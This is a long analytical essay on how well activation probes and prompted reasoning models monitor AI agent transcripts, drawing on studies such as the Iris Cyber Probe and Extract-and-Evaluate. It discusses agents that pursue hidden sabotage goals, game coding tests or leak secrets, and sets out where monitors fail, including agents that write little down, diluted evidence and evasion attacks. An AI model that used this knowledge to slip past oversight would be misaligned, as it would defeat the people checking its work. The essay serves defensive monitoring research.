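A recurrent head reads the transcript token by token and carries a state forward, so it seems to have as many rounds of computation as there are tokens. Whether it really does depends on how it updates the state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal study updates of the form

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the state, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ are matrices. The exponential moving average from the previous section is the simplest case, with $A_t = 1-\alpha$.

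If $A_t$ is the same at every token, or is diagonal, the model provably stays inside TC⁰. This result covers S4 and Mamba, two well-known designs of this type. Because the update is linear, a circuit can expand the whole recurrence into one long sum and compute the terms in parallel, rather than processing the tokens one at a time.

Applying a nonlinear function at every update, as a classic recurrent neural network does, removes the limit. So does letting $A_t$ be a full matrix that depends on the current input. Merrill and colleagues trained single-layer models of both kinds on sequences of rearrangements, and both learned to track them at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew longer.

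So a recurrent head with the right kind of update can avoid the limit, but I still don't expect one to solve the accounts problem in practice.

The models in these experiments saw the correct state at every step during training, and the rules never changed. A monitoring head usually gets only one label per transcript, and the accounts, files and permissions differ between transcripts. A reasoning monitor can read the rules in each transcript and apply them.

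### How long a log has to be

The limit on a single pass applies only once the input is long enough, and the theorem doesn't specify that length. A network can combine swaps in pairs rather than go through the table row by row. It can combine swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and so on, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. Eight swaps take three rounds, and doubling the length of the log adds only one more.

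Merrill and Sabharwal use this idea to construct a transformer with $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers for a log of $n$ entries. By that formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for 262,144. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it omits the rounding up.) They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on rearrangements of five objects and found that each doubling of the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the theoretical 4. Widening the network helped far less, since doubling the width added only about seven entries to the length it could handle.

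In principle, an 80-layer backbone could therefore track more role swaps than almost any agent will make, so the theorem alone gives little reason to think that a head on a large model must fail.

The evidence on what networks actually learn favours writing. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the same kind of problem, with 60 possible answers. Networks that wrote out every intermediate result were right every time, at all lengths up to 128. When filler replaced the written steps, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, which is chance. Networks trained to answer without writing could follow about 8 entries with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

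Trained networks also did worse than the theory allows. On an easier problem that a fixed-depth circuit can solve at any length, the networks without written steps reached only 25% accuracy at length 128. Networks that wrote down only some of the intermediate results stayed at chance on the hard problem, although the theory does not rule out skipping every other row.

General-purpose language models did much worse. He and colleagues described the problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters as a series of rotations of an object. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. This only weakly supports the theorem, because the models did equally badly on a version that needs only counting. They had evidently not learned to do either kind of tracking without written reasoning.

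With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight. No model scored above 7.5% on more than eight. The task was harder than the accounts example because the prompt defined each rotation by its effect on all 60 orientations. Even so, a monitor may well make a mistake in a running table, and the error then carries into every later row.

Newer models can reason more without writing out their steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that monitors are losing some of the properties they depend on. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports one of the measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026): without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about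 6 minutes.

Greater depth may explain part of that jump, but probably not most of it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's previous models is possible and may have contributed to Astra's less informative written reasoning.

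Some designs would loosen the limit much further. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal vectors back in without turning them into text, so both gain depth with each repetition. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, already has recurrent-style layers that give it more depth per layer than a standard transformer. A score head on such a model could use longer chains of computation. But extra hidden depth also weakens the case for trusting a small frozen model, which rests on how little the model can plan in a single pass.

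### How much serial work a real transcript needs

The billing example from the first section needs very few layers. The monitor has to connect the login at step 6 with the ban in step 1, and one attention layer can fetch information from any earlier token. If a score head misses that run, the likely cause is dilution or poor training data, not too few layers.

Some kinds of harm do require longer chains. An agent might copy a confidential file, rename the copy, pack it into an archive, move the archive and finally upload it under a harmless name. Following the file is a version of graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point in a graph to another. Fixed-depth transformers probably can't solve this for graphs of every size either. For limited sizes, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ points, so 32 layers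 would cover 128 files. But it also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 files, which a frozen backbone reading an ordinary transcript doesn't have.

Often the transcript already includes the intermediate results. An agent that has rearranged five accounts may well list them afterwards to check its work, and the tool result then shows who the administrator is. He and colleagues prove more generally that once a model has finished its written reasoning, it needs only one further pass to read off the answer. If the agent in the example had written the running table in its own messages, a head on a capable backbone could in principle read the last row.

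A single pass could even check the table. Each row follows from the row above and one log entry, so the pass can check all the rows in parallel and then test whether every check succeeded. This fails if the agent leaves rows out. If the agent writes only its conclusion, checking that conclusion from the log takes as much serial work as reaching it. The limit on a single pass therefore matters most when an agent has something to hide and writes little down. Tool results offer some protection, since an agent can't easily avoid producing them.

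### Using generation to find the evidence

Written reasoning may help on long transcripts mostly because a monitor can write down which passages matter and then judge them without the rest of the transcript. This is simpler than keeping a running table.

Extract-and-Evaluate divides this work between two model calls. An extractor reads the agent's reasoning and actions, considers what looks suspicious and quotes the relevant excerpts. An evaluator then gives the suspicion score after seeing only those excerpts and a description of the agent's task. In the billing run, the evaluator might read the user's instructions next to the login command and almost nothing else, so the rest of the transcript would not dilute the evidence as it does in a long forward pass.

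It also removes most of the agent's excuses. In the transcripts used to test the method, agents often discussed their harmful side task so openly that monitors assumed the user had asked for it, even though they could see the user's real instructions. Monitors that saw less of the transcript often did better than those that saw all of it.

The largest gain came on BigCodeBench-Sabotage, a set of programming problems in which the agent sometimes also pursues a hidden harmful goal. With GPT-4.1-mini as both extractor and evaluator, Extract-and-Evaluate caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the best alternative at a false positive rate of 1%. On the subtler side tasks, the gain was 19.9 points. Using the stronger GPT-4.1 as the evaluator raised the overall gain to 31.5 points, though the alternatives still used only the weaker model. The change added little cost because the evaluator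 reads much less than the extractor.

These numbers provide little evidence about long transcripts, since the problems in BigCodeBench-Sabotage take a single step. The results were less impressive on SHADE-Arena, where agents work through long series of actions. A monitor built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best there when it read the whole transcript. The extractor quite often classified the side task as harmless, or produced a justification for it, and so left out the most incriminating passages, which the evaluator could not recover.

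TRACE is aimed more directly at evidence that lies many steps apart. It works through triage, inspection and judgement, and links findings from distant parts of the transcript before reaching a verdict. These links are essential for catching the file that is renamed four times, because each command looks routine until the monitor connects it to the one before.

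## How do the two compare when tested on the same data?

Several groups have tested score heads and language models on the same texts, and the heads matched or beat the language models more often than one would expect given the limits of a single pass. But in most of these tests, the researchers had trained the head for the task and only prompted the language model, which wrote little or no reasoning before giving its score.

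### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious damage, such as requests for medical or investment advice. These agent-side probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B as it takes part in the conversation. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples and labeled the test data, which came from six existing datasets, including medical notes, posts about mental health and records of tool use.

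The best probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the test sets, about as good as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using about a millionth of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues found a smaller compute advantage on jailbreaks, where their linear probes performed only as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

All the monitors in the high-stakes study judge in one pass, without writing any reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues gave each prompted model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. For the fine-tuned models, they replaced the output layer with a classifier and trained the whole network.

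At a strict threshold of 1% FPR, the largest prompted model, Llama-3.3-70B, still caught more of the high-stakes cases than the best probe on the same network, 55% compared with 43%. The prompted copy had the advantage of receiving its instructions before the conversation, so it could process the conversation in light of the question. It also had the advantage of using all 80 layers, while the probe read layer 31 of a network that had not been given those instructions.

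The probes improved when they were also trained on labelled examples from the setting where they would be used. According to a shorter account by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 32 such examples raised the probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models. But they did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so it is unclear whether probes benefit more from them than those models would.

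### The Iris Cyber Probe

The conversations in that study had at most 4,000 tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a head on agent transcripts of up to 221,000 tokens, with a median of about 19,000. The head, called the Iris Cyber Probe, reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. It is meant to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks and the points where the agent provides that help.

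At every token, the probe takes the 5,120 numbers entering one of Beam's layers and compresses them into 64 features. A recurrent unit uses these features to update a memory of 128 numbers, from which the probe computes the token's score. The probe has 349,697 parameters. Its memory allows an early request to affect the score of a much later command, but doesn't lift the limit on what a single pass can compute, because the memory updates are diagonal, which keeps them within TC⁰.

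Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 52,387 conversations. About half came from deployed systems. Most of the rest came from an automated campaign in which one model tried to persuade another to do harmful work, and outside vendors supplied the remainder. They divided the conversations into chunks that each covered one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately, producing just over a million labels.

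Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three prompted language models: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model received the policy on cyber misuse and one marked chunk with the text before it, and returned a score from 0 to 100. For every monitor, they set thresholds on validation data to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts. The table gives the results on 6,282 new transcripts, in percent, and includes two simpler heads trained on the same chunk labels.

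| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful transcripts caught | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1 | 10.8 | 94.1 | 5.4 |
| Head without memory | 83.3 | 8.7 | 92.7 | 5.3 |
| Head with attention pooling | 88.4 | 16.7 | 93.0 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7 | 7.2 | 92.6 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6 | 5.1 | 90.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0 | 3.5 | 85.8 | 4.8 |

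The main result, the probe's 20-point lead over Kimi K3 on chunks, somewhat overstates the difference because the thresholds equalise false alarms on transcripts, not on chunks, and the probe flagged 50% more harmless chunks than Kimi K3. A fairer measure is partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The probe still leads, with 0.884 against 0.781.

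The probe's lead shrinks to 1.5 points on whole transcripts, because a monitor catches a transcript if it flags any part of it, and the user's request is often the easiest part to flag. Kimi K3 caught 84.9% of the harmful requests but only 67.5% of the chunks in which the agent gave harmful help. The probe caught 94.7% of the requests and 92.4% of the chunks. When a user is misusing an agent, catching the request is usually enough. But when an agent misbehaves on its own initiative, there is no harmful request to catch, so a monitor would have to recognise the actions themselves. Alfano and colleagues did not test the probe on such agents.

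The gap widens again with stricter thresholds, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless transcripts. The probe caught 80.2% of harmful transcripts. GLM-5.3 Flash caught 73.3% and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%, and both flagged slightly more harmless transcripts than the probe did.

In one case, the probe caught a user who presented the destruction of a company's accounts as a routine step in closing down a system. It flagged both the request and the agent's command to overwrite the ledger with random data. Kimi K3 gave the two chunks scores of 55 and 50, below its thresholds of 63 for requests and 73 for the agent's actions, so it flagged neither.

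In 795 of the 2,828 harmful transcripts (28%), the probe first raised the alarm after the first harmful chunk had ended. It also flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful transcripts, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless transcripts. Alfano and colleagues reviewed these false alarms and thought that many of the chunks were harmful, so some of the labels may be wrong. The probe's memory of an earlier harmful request could also keep its score high.

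Labelling chunks matters less if the goal is only to choose which transcripts to audit. Alfano and colleagues trained matched heads with a single label per transcript. These heads were much worse at locating harm but slightly better at picking out harmful transcripts, with a partial AUROC of 0.950 to 0.960, compared with 0.939 to 0.947 for the heads trained on chunk labels.

The probe was also tested on a replay of attacks recorded by the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker had got past Beam's safeguards in 8.27% of 15,507 attempts. The probe flagged all but 87 of the successful attacks, which would have cut the success rate to 0.56%. The attacker had never received feedback from the probe, so the replay does not test whether the attacker could have learned to evade it.

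The head needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a 300,000th of what Kimi K3 needs to process one new token. On a server with four graphics processors and 64 users, it still reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when sharing one of the processors. Giving the head a fifth processor to itself lowered the reduction to 0.6%, but that is a lot of extra hardware for such a small classifier.

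### Where the language models did better

The probe's advantage disappeared on isolated requests. Alfano and colleagues tested the probe and the three language models on 1,000 harmful requests about attack techniques and 750 harmless security questions from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark. The probe had the highest AUROC over all thresholds, at 0.962, but all three language models did better at FPRs below 10%. Their partial AUROCs ranged from 0.877 to 0.893, compared with 0.867 for the probe. Each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.01, so the language models' lead is only weak evidence that they are better in this range.

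The false alarm rates differed more clearly. With the thresholds from the 5% setting, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. Switching from Kimi K3 to the probe would raise recall by about three percentage points and roughly double the false alarms.

The language models also raised fewer false alarms on ordinary programming work. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 18 (0.56%) at the 5% setting, while Kimi K3 flagged one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three and GLM-5.3 Flash none. But the language models had far fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The probe scored every token, in sessions of up to about a million tokens, and could raise an alarm at any of them. The language models judged each session as a whole, or in a few large parts if it was very long, with thresholds set separately for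 that task. Because all the sessions were harmless, the test also can't measure how much harm the language models would have missed in return for fewer false alarms.

Longer transcripts made every method worse. As the amount of text before a chunk grew, the partial AUROC of the heads and the language models fell, though the probe stayed ahead throughout. Alfano and colleagues measured this only on transcripts from their own attack campaign, and only 29 of those had more than 128,000 tokens before the chunk in question. Later chunks also differ in content from earlier ones, so the decline may not be due to length alone. It does at least suggest that the language models' limited reasoning gave them no special protection against long inputs. (The long-input tests by Kramár and colleagues gave no clear winner either.)

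A head depends on training data that resembles the transcripts it will monitor. When Alfano and colleagues trained the probe only on their attack campaign, it scored 0.937 on new transcripts from that campaign but 0.698 on transcripts from deployed systems and vendors. Replacing part of the training data with examples from those sources raised the 0.698 to 0.836. A prompted model needs no such examples, so it may be the better choice for an operator who has just deployed a new agent and has few labelled transcripts.

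### Did the language models reason before scoring?

The three models probably reasoned a little before giving their scores. Alfano and colleagues ran them at low reasoning effort and told them to return only a score, but the models could generate at least 4,096 tokens per reply, so they had room to reason first. Alfano and colleagues don't report how much reasoning the models produced or give results for higher effort. For the ledger example, Kimi K3's saved output contains only the scores, so nobody can tell why it rated the destruction of the accounts at about 50.

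The 72.7% therefore measures quick judgements made in one call per chunk. It gives little evidence of how well a monitor would do if it first wrote out a running table, or collected the suspicious passages and judged them separately.

The labels came from a much more thorough process. A language model divided each conversation into chunks and answered a series of policy questions about each chunk over several calls. When an answer was uncertain, it asked more specific questions or followed both branches. A chunk received a label only if all the branches led to the same verdict. The head learned from about a million of these verdicts, and the test measured its agreement with others from the same process. The prompted models had only the written policy, with 42 detailed criteria and some examples. Part of the head's lead may come from having learned how the labeling model applies the policy.

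Written reasoning contributed to both sides of the comparison. The head uses no compute on reasoning when it runs, but it reproduces conclusions that a language model had reached by reasoning at length. Its success shows that a head can learn many of those conclusions. The test can't show whether the head would beat the labelling process, because that process defined the right answers.

Alfano and colleagues did not train a text classifier on the same labels, so their results don't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of reading activations. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), a smaller study, includes such a classifier. In its setup, one agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token, that it must not share, and another agent asks for it for up to 20 rounds. The aim is to predict, before the first agent writes its next output, whether that output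 will leak the secret.

An agent-side probe on Qwen3-32B caught 82% of the leaks at a threshold chosen to flag 5% of harmless calls to the model. A commercial decision model called Jev, which reads the conversation as text and returns a probability in one pass, caught 26% at a similar false-alarm rate. This gap doesn't by itself show that activations are far more informative than text, because Raghav trained a classifier that only counts words on the same labelled calls, and it came close to the probe. Its AUROC was 0.96, against 0.98 for the probe and 0.75 for Jev.

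Most of the probe's advantage over Jev therefore came from training on labels. The test had only 38 leaks, and all six scenarios followed one template, which probably made word counts unusually effective. A word counter might do far worse on the varied transcripts in the Iris study. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that activations explain all of a trained head's lead over a prompted model.

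### A head on a separate code reviewer

All the heads discussed so far are meant to read the activations of the model being monitored. A company whose agent has private weights needs a head on the monitor instead, for example on an open model that reviews the agent's code.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tested this arrangement on Python code. Wiryadi fitted linear probes to five open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, using pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. The training pairs covered four types of flaw, and the test cases came from real disclosed vulnerabilities of other types. For the 147 test cases in which the fix changed a single function, Wiryadi measured how often each monitor rated the vulnerable version as riskier than the fixed one.

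He also asked the same five models the question directly, with no examples, with a few examples, or after a written chain of reasoning. In each case he compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the answer. The table shows the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral-Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
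|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 61.2 | 66.2 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Asked, with written reasoning | 57.8 | 55.5 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| Asked, a few examples | 44.5 | 56.5 | 35.4 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Asked, no examples | 43.8 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 48.6 | 50.3 |

The probe ranked more pairs correctly than every form of questioning on every model. Its lead over written reasoning was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder, however, and written reasoning improved on the plain question for all five models. (DeepSeek-Coder did worse than guessing when asked, perhaps because a fix often adds security checks, which can make code look like a place where something might go wrong.)

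The test also put the reasoning models at a disadvantage, because answer probabilities are a poor guide to a model's confidence after written reasoning. Wiryadi also looked at the models' literal yes-or-no answers, but they gave both versions of a function the same answer in 72% to 97% of cases, so most pairs could not be ranked. Having the models state a score from 0 to 100 might have separated more pairs, but he did not try this.

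Training again favoured the probe, which had learned from pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, while the models had at most a few examples. Ranking a function above its own fix is also easier than deciding whether to flag a single function. In practice, a reviewer gets one version of the code and has to compare its score with a fixed threshold, and Wiryadi leaves the choice of a usable threshold for unfamiliar flaws to future work. The success rate of 61% to 67% on pairs is evidence that the activations contain useful information, but the probe is still far from being a working monitor.

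### How much does a separate reader lose?

A head on a separate model can't use the computations that produced the agent's behaviour. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, found that this disadvantage can be small. They tested monitors on whether a model had changed its answer because of a hint from the user or an instruction hidden in a tool result. They compared monitors that used the model's internal states from the original run with monitors that used the states the same model computed when it reread the run, for instance as a transcript pasted into a single message.

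Training on the original states raised the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best form of rereading. The advantage was larger when rewording the input would have changed the model's behaviour, presumably because those decisions depend on details that a transcript conveys less reliably. But the model always reread its own runs, and its answers were a single token long. A small model rereading a long run by a much stronger agent may lose considerably more.

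In the Iris study, some transcripts came from DeepSeek V4.1. Alfano and colleagues ran these through Beam as text because the head always used Beam's activations, so for these transcripts it was in effect a monitor-side head. After training only on Beam's own transcripts, the head scored a partial AUROC of 0.926 on DeepSeek's, slightly above the 0.919 of a head trained on DeepSeek's. So a monitor-side head can work on long agent transcripts, at least when the reader is a very large model and the harm is a user's attempt at a cyberattack.

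Evidence on small, trusted monitors is much thinner. In the closest test, Ferrao and Kumar ran their one-pass Gleipnir monitors on six benchmarks not used in training and measured partial AUROC up to an FPR of 20%. The 27-billion-parameter monitor averaged 0.951, compared with 0.942 for the strongest reasoning monitor. This is the best result for one-pass scoring on the task that matters most for AI control. However, Gleipnir uses LoRA, so the result shows how well a small model can do without written reasoning, but not how well a head can do on frozen features.

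Model size also made a large difference. Ferrao and Kumar's training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.792 on the same benchmarks, so a model small enough to be trusted easily may be too weak to monitor well. On attacks designed to evade monitors, both sizes fell far behind the strongest model tested. Probes that Ferrao and Kumar trained on the unadapted models learned better from a stronger model's probabilities than from plain labels. This gives developers some guidance on how to train a frozen head on a small trusted model, but little evidence on how it would compare with a monitor that reasons at length over the same transcripts.

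## Does the loss come from freezing the model or from giving up the reasoning?

A developer who replaces a fine-tuned reasoning monitor with a probe returns the backbone to its original weights and also gives up the written analysis. If the probe then misses more harmful runs, the developer can't tell from the comparison which change caused the loss, and the remedies differ. If freezing the model caused it, the developer can tune the weights and still score each transcript in one pass, but if giving up the reasoning caused it, they can prompt a model that hasn't been fine-tuned to write an analysis.

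The two choices give four combinations:

| | Score read directly | Score read after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights frozen** | Linear probes and other score heads; a prompted model's answer-token probability | Prompted reasoning monitors, such as Extract-and-Evaluate |
| **Weights tuned** | Gleipnir and other LoRA monitors; separate models trained as classifiers | Models trained to write a rationale and then a verdict |

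Replacing a fine-tuned reasoning monitor with a probe is a diagonal move, from the bottom right to the top left.

LoRA belongs in the bottom row because it changes the activations. It also performs like full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two on a prompt-safety task, with 15 training runs each. LoRA reached 84.45% accuracy and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which are equivalent within a margin of one percentage point. An earlier round with other learning rates was inconclusive, so a poor result with LoRA may come from its settings.

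The answer probability of a prompted model belongs in the top left, next to the probes. To score a possible next token, a language model multiplies its final activation $h$ by a vector for that token. If $u_1$ and $u_0$ are the vectors for the answers 1 and 0, the probability of 1 against 0 is

$$s = \sigma\big((u_1 - u_0)^\top h\big)$$

This is a linear probe on the last token. Its weights come from pretraining, whereas an ordinary probe learns them from labelled transcripts.

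### One model in all four combinations

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B on classifying user prompts and chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. The model was either only prompted or fine-tuned, and in each case it either answered at once or reasoned first. The fine-tuning used GuardReasoner, a public dataset of about 127,000 examples with labels and written reasoning. The table shows recall at an FPR of 1%, averaged over nine test sets.

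| | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen** | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| **Tuned** | 40.0% | 13.8% |

Tuning raised performance by 8.2 points when the model answered directly and lowered it by 15.7 points when it reasoned. Reasoning lowered performance by 2.3 points in the frozen model and by 26.2 in the tuned one. The effects of tuning and reasoning depend on each other, so the loss can't be divided into fixed shares for freezing the model and giving up the reasoning.

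In this experiment, switching from the tuned model that reasons to the frozen model that answers directly raised recall from 13.8% to 31.8%. Accuracy at the default threshold fell only slightly, from 80.6% to 80.0%.

The frozen model in this test was only prompted, and a probe trained on the same labels might have done better. The tuned model's training examples all included reasoning, so a model trained on labels alone might get a result higher or lower than 40.0%.

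### How much freezing costs

The loss from freezing the model is easiest to see when none of the monitors reason. In a 2025 study of reusing a model's representations, Cunningham and colleagues trained several one-pass detectors for prompts that seek information about biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and tested on about 4,000 disguised harmful questions and 2,500 attacks that human testers had used successfully against other Claude models. They scored each detector by the area under its recall curve for FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, with FPR on a logarithmic scale to give strict thresholds more weight.

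Each detector below uses the same large model. The last column compares it with smaller, separate models that Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned in full.

| Detector | What training changes | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with mean pooling | a linear head | worse than a separate model 0.6% of the size |
| Probe with a moving average | a linear head | between separate models 2% and 9% of the size |
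| One retrained layer | the final layer | slightly better than a separate model 25% of the size |
| Fully tuned model | every layer | slightly better than one retrained layer |

A linear probe thus loses much of the benefit of a large model, but retraining a single layer recovers most of it. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain. If the frozen layers had failed to compute something important, tuning more of them should have helped. More likely, the information is already there and a linear head is too simple to extract it. A transformer layer can compare tokens with one another and combine features nonlinearly, while a linear probe scores each token separately. Most of the loss in this study therefore seems to come from the head, which a developer can make more powerful without changing the layers below it.

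Using a larger frozen model also helped with unfamiliar attacks. Larger detectors with only a few retrained layers fitted the synthetic training data less well than smaller, fully tuned models, but they did just as well on the test attacks. However, the attackers had never faced these detectors, so the study doesn't show how well any of them would catch someone trying to evade it.

Appending a question to the text can also adapt the features without changing any weights. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added a question to the end of each text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token. A token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so a question at the end doesn't change the passage's activations. As the model processes the question,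 the attention layers bring in relevant information from the passage, and the probe reads the result. The model can process the passage once for several questions, because only the ending differs.

They tested this on GPT-4o with film reviews, answers to factual questions, and passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence. The question improved the probe most when there were few labelled examples. The model's own yes-or-no probability was a good baseline, but with enough labels the probes could beat it, most clearly at spotting false answers. Putting up to 32 labelled examples into the prompt did not produce a similar gain. Asking the question before the passage as well as after it lets the model process the whole passage with the task already in context, but this helped only slightly more.

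Appending a question doesn't always justify the extra computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, a probe on an appended question did about as well as the moving average, which uses roughly a thirtieth of the computation. Tillman and Mossing did not fine-tune a model for comparison either, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods. Fine-tuning can therefore still be useful when a model's features are good.

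Oldfield and colleagues combined a frozen model with a tuned one. Their monitor processes the transcript with the original weights and switches on a LoRA adapter only for the question that follows. At token $t$, each adapted weight matrix becomes

$$W + m_t BA$$

where $m_t$ is 0 throughout the transcript and 1 from the start of the question. The training can therefore change how the monitor reads the stored activations of the transcript, but not the activations themselves.

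When the monitor had to spot answers that a user's hint had changed, the adapter raised the AUROC across four models from 0.64–0.80 without training to 0.96–0.98. The frozen activations evidently contained nearly everything the monitor needed. Oldfield and colleagues did not test an adapter that was active from the first token, so their results don't show whether freezing caused the small remaining shortfall. Their transcripts were also short.

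### When tuning pays off

Tuning helped a small model much more than a large one on agent transcripts. Ferrao and Kumar read the answer probability before and after LoRA training, so the comparison doesn't involve reasoning. Their 4-billion-parameter model's partial AUROC rose from 0.618 to 0.770 on the six benchmarks it had not trained on, and its recall at a 1% FPR rose from 38.6% to 60.6%. The 27-billion-parameter model's partial AUROC rose from 0.890 to 0.951, and its recall from 80.4% to 87.4%.

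About three quarters of the larger model's modest gain came from SHADE-Arena, where one task about booking flights makes up 39% of the transcripts. On the other five benchmarks, tuning raised its score by only about 0.02 on average.

Tuning can also make a monitor worse at recognising harm that its training data didn't cover. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and paired each with a harmless response to the same task. They trained Qwen3-4B as a monitor, using LoRA on up to 153,581 other examples. After training on insecure code and similar violations, the monitor missed none of the test cases of that type, down from 59%, and falsely flagged only 3% of the harmless ones. But it now missed 86% of the cases in which a model had gamed a coding task, for instance by exploiting a loophole in the tests.

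Even after training on every available category, the model missed 70% of unseen cases of gaming, compared with 49% for the untuned model. After training on examples of flattery and bias, it missed few cases in almost every category but raised false alarms on 64% to 93% of harmless cases.

Some of these changes may only reflect a different threshold. The monitors answered yes or no, and training on the full dataset made them less likely to raise an alarm in general. A monitor that raises fewer alarms will miss more cases even if it still ranks them as suspicious, and an operator could correct that by lowering the threshold. Yang and colleagues report no ranking measure that would show whether this happened.

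The results are therefore better evidence that narrow training data is harmful than that freezing the model helps. Yang and colleagues did not train a probe on the same examples, and probes can also generalise poorly, as the Iris probe did after training on a single attack campaign. Ferrao and Kumar's gains probably carried over to new benchmarks because most of their training and test transcripts share a design, in which an agent pursues a hidden harmful goal alongside its real task.

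### Why written reasoning can lower recall

Chegini and colleagues' result for Llama-3-8B comes from a larger study that covers hallucination detection as well as safety. In hallucination detection, a model decides whether the documents supplied with a question support a given answer. They tested ordinary language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, three reasoning models and several fine-tuned classifiers. To get a score after the reasoning, they stopped the model just before its verdict and compared the probabilities of the two possible labels. Without reasoning, they compared those probabilities at the start of the answer.

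Reasoning usually raised accuracy at the default threshold. The tuned safety classifier was right in 80.6% of cases with reasoning and about 77% without. But its false alarm rate with reasoning was 15.3%, far too high for most uses. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold to bring that rate down to 1%, recall fell from 76.9% to the 13.8% in the table.

An invented example shows how accuracy and recall can move in opposite directions. Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 harmless texts and 100 harmful ones. When it reasons, it scores 90 harmful and 30 harmless texts close to 0.99 and the rest near 0. When it answers directly, 85 harmful and 80 harmless texts score above 0.5, but only 60 harmful and 10 harmless texts score above 0.7.

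At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning monitor is more accurate than the direct monitor, at 96% against 91%. But an FPR of 1% allows only ten false alarms. The direct monitor meets that limit at a threshold of 0.7 and catches 60% of the harmful texts. To meet it, the reasoning monitor needs a threshold inside its cluster of scores at 0.99. If the order within that cluster is random, excluding two thirds of the false alarms also excludes two thirds of the harmful texts, and recall drops to about 30%.

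Recall at a fixed FPR depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so extreme scores reduce it only when mistakes rank among the correct alarms. Chegini and colleagues found such mistakes in the tuned safety classifier. With reasoning, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. Without reasoning, more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the mistakes tended to have lower confidence.

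They also tracked the score while the model was reasoning. In one case, a safe prompt's estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average score across all the false alarms rose in the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. False alarms have final scores above 0.5 by definition, so their average would probably rise even if reasoning moved scores up and down at random.

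Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave a number from 0 to 100 along with its verdict, and Chegini and colleagues compared recall at a 1% FPR for both kinds of score:

| Score used | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
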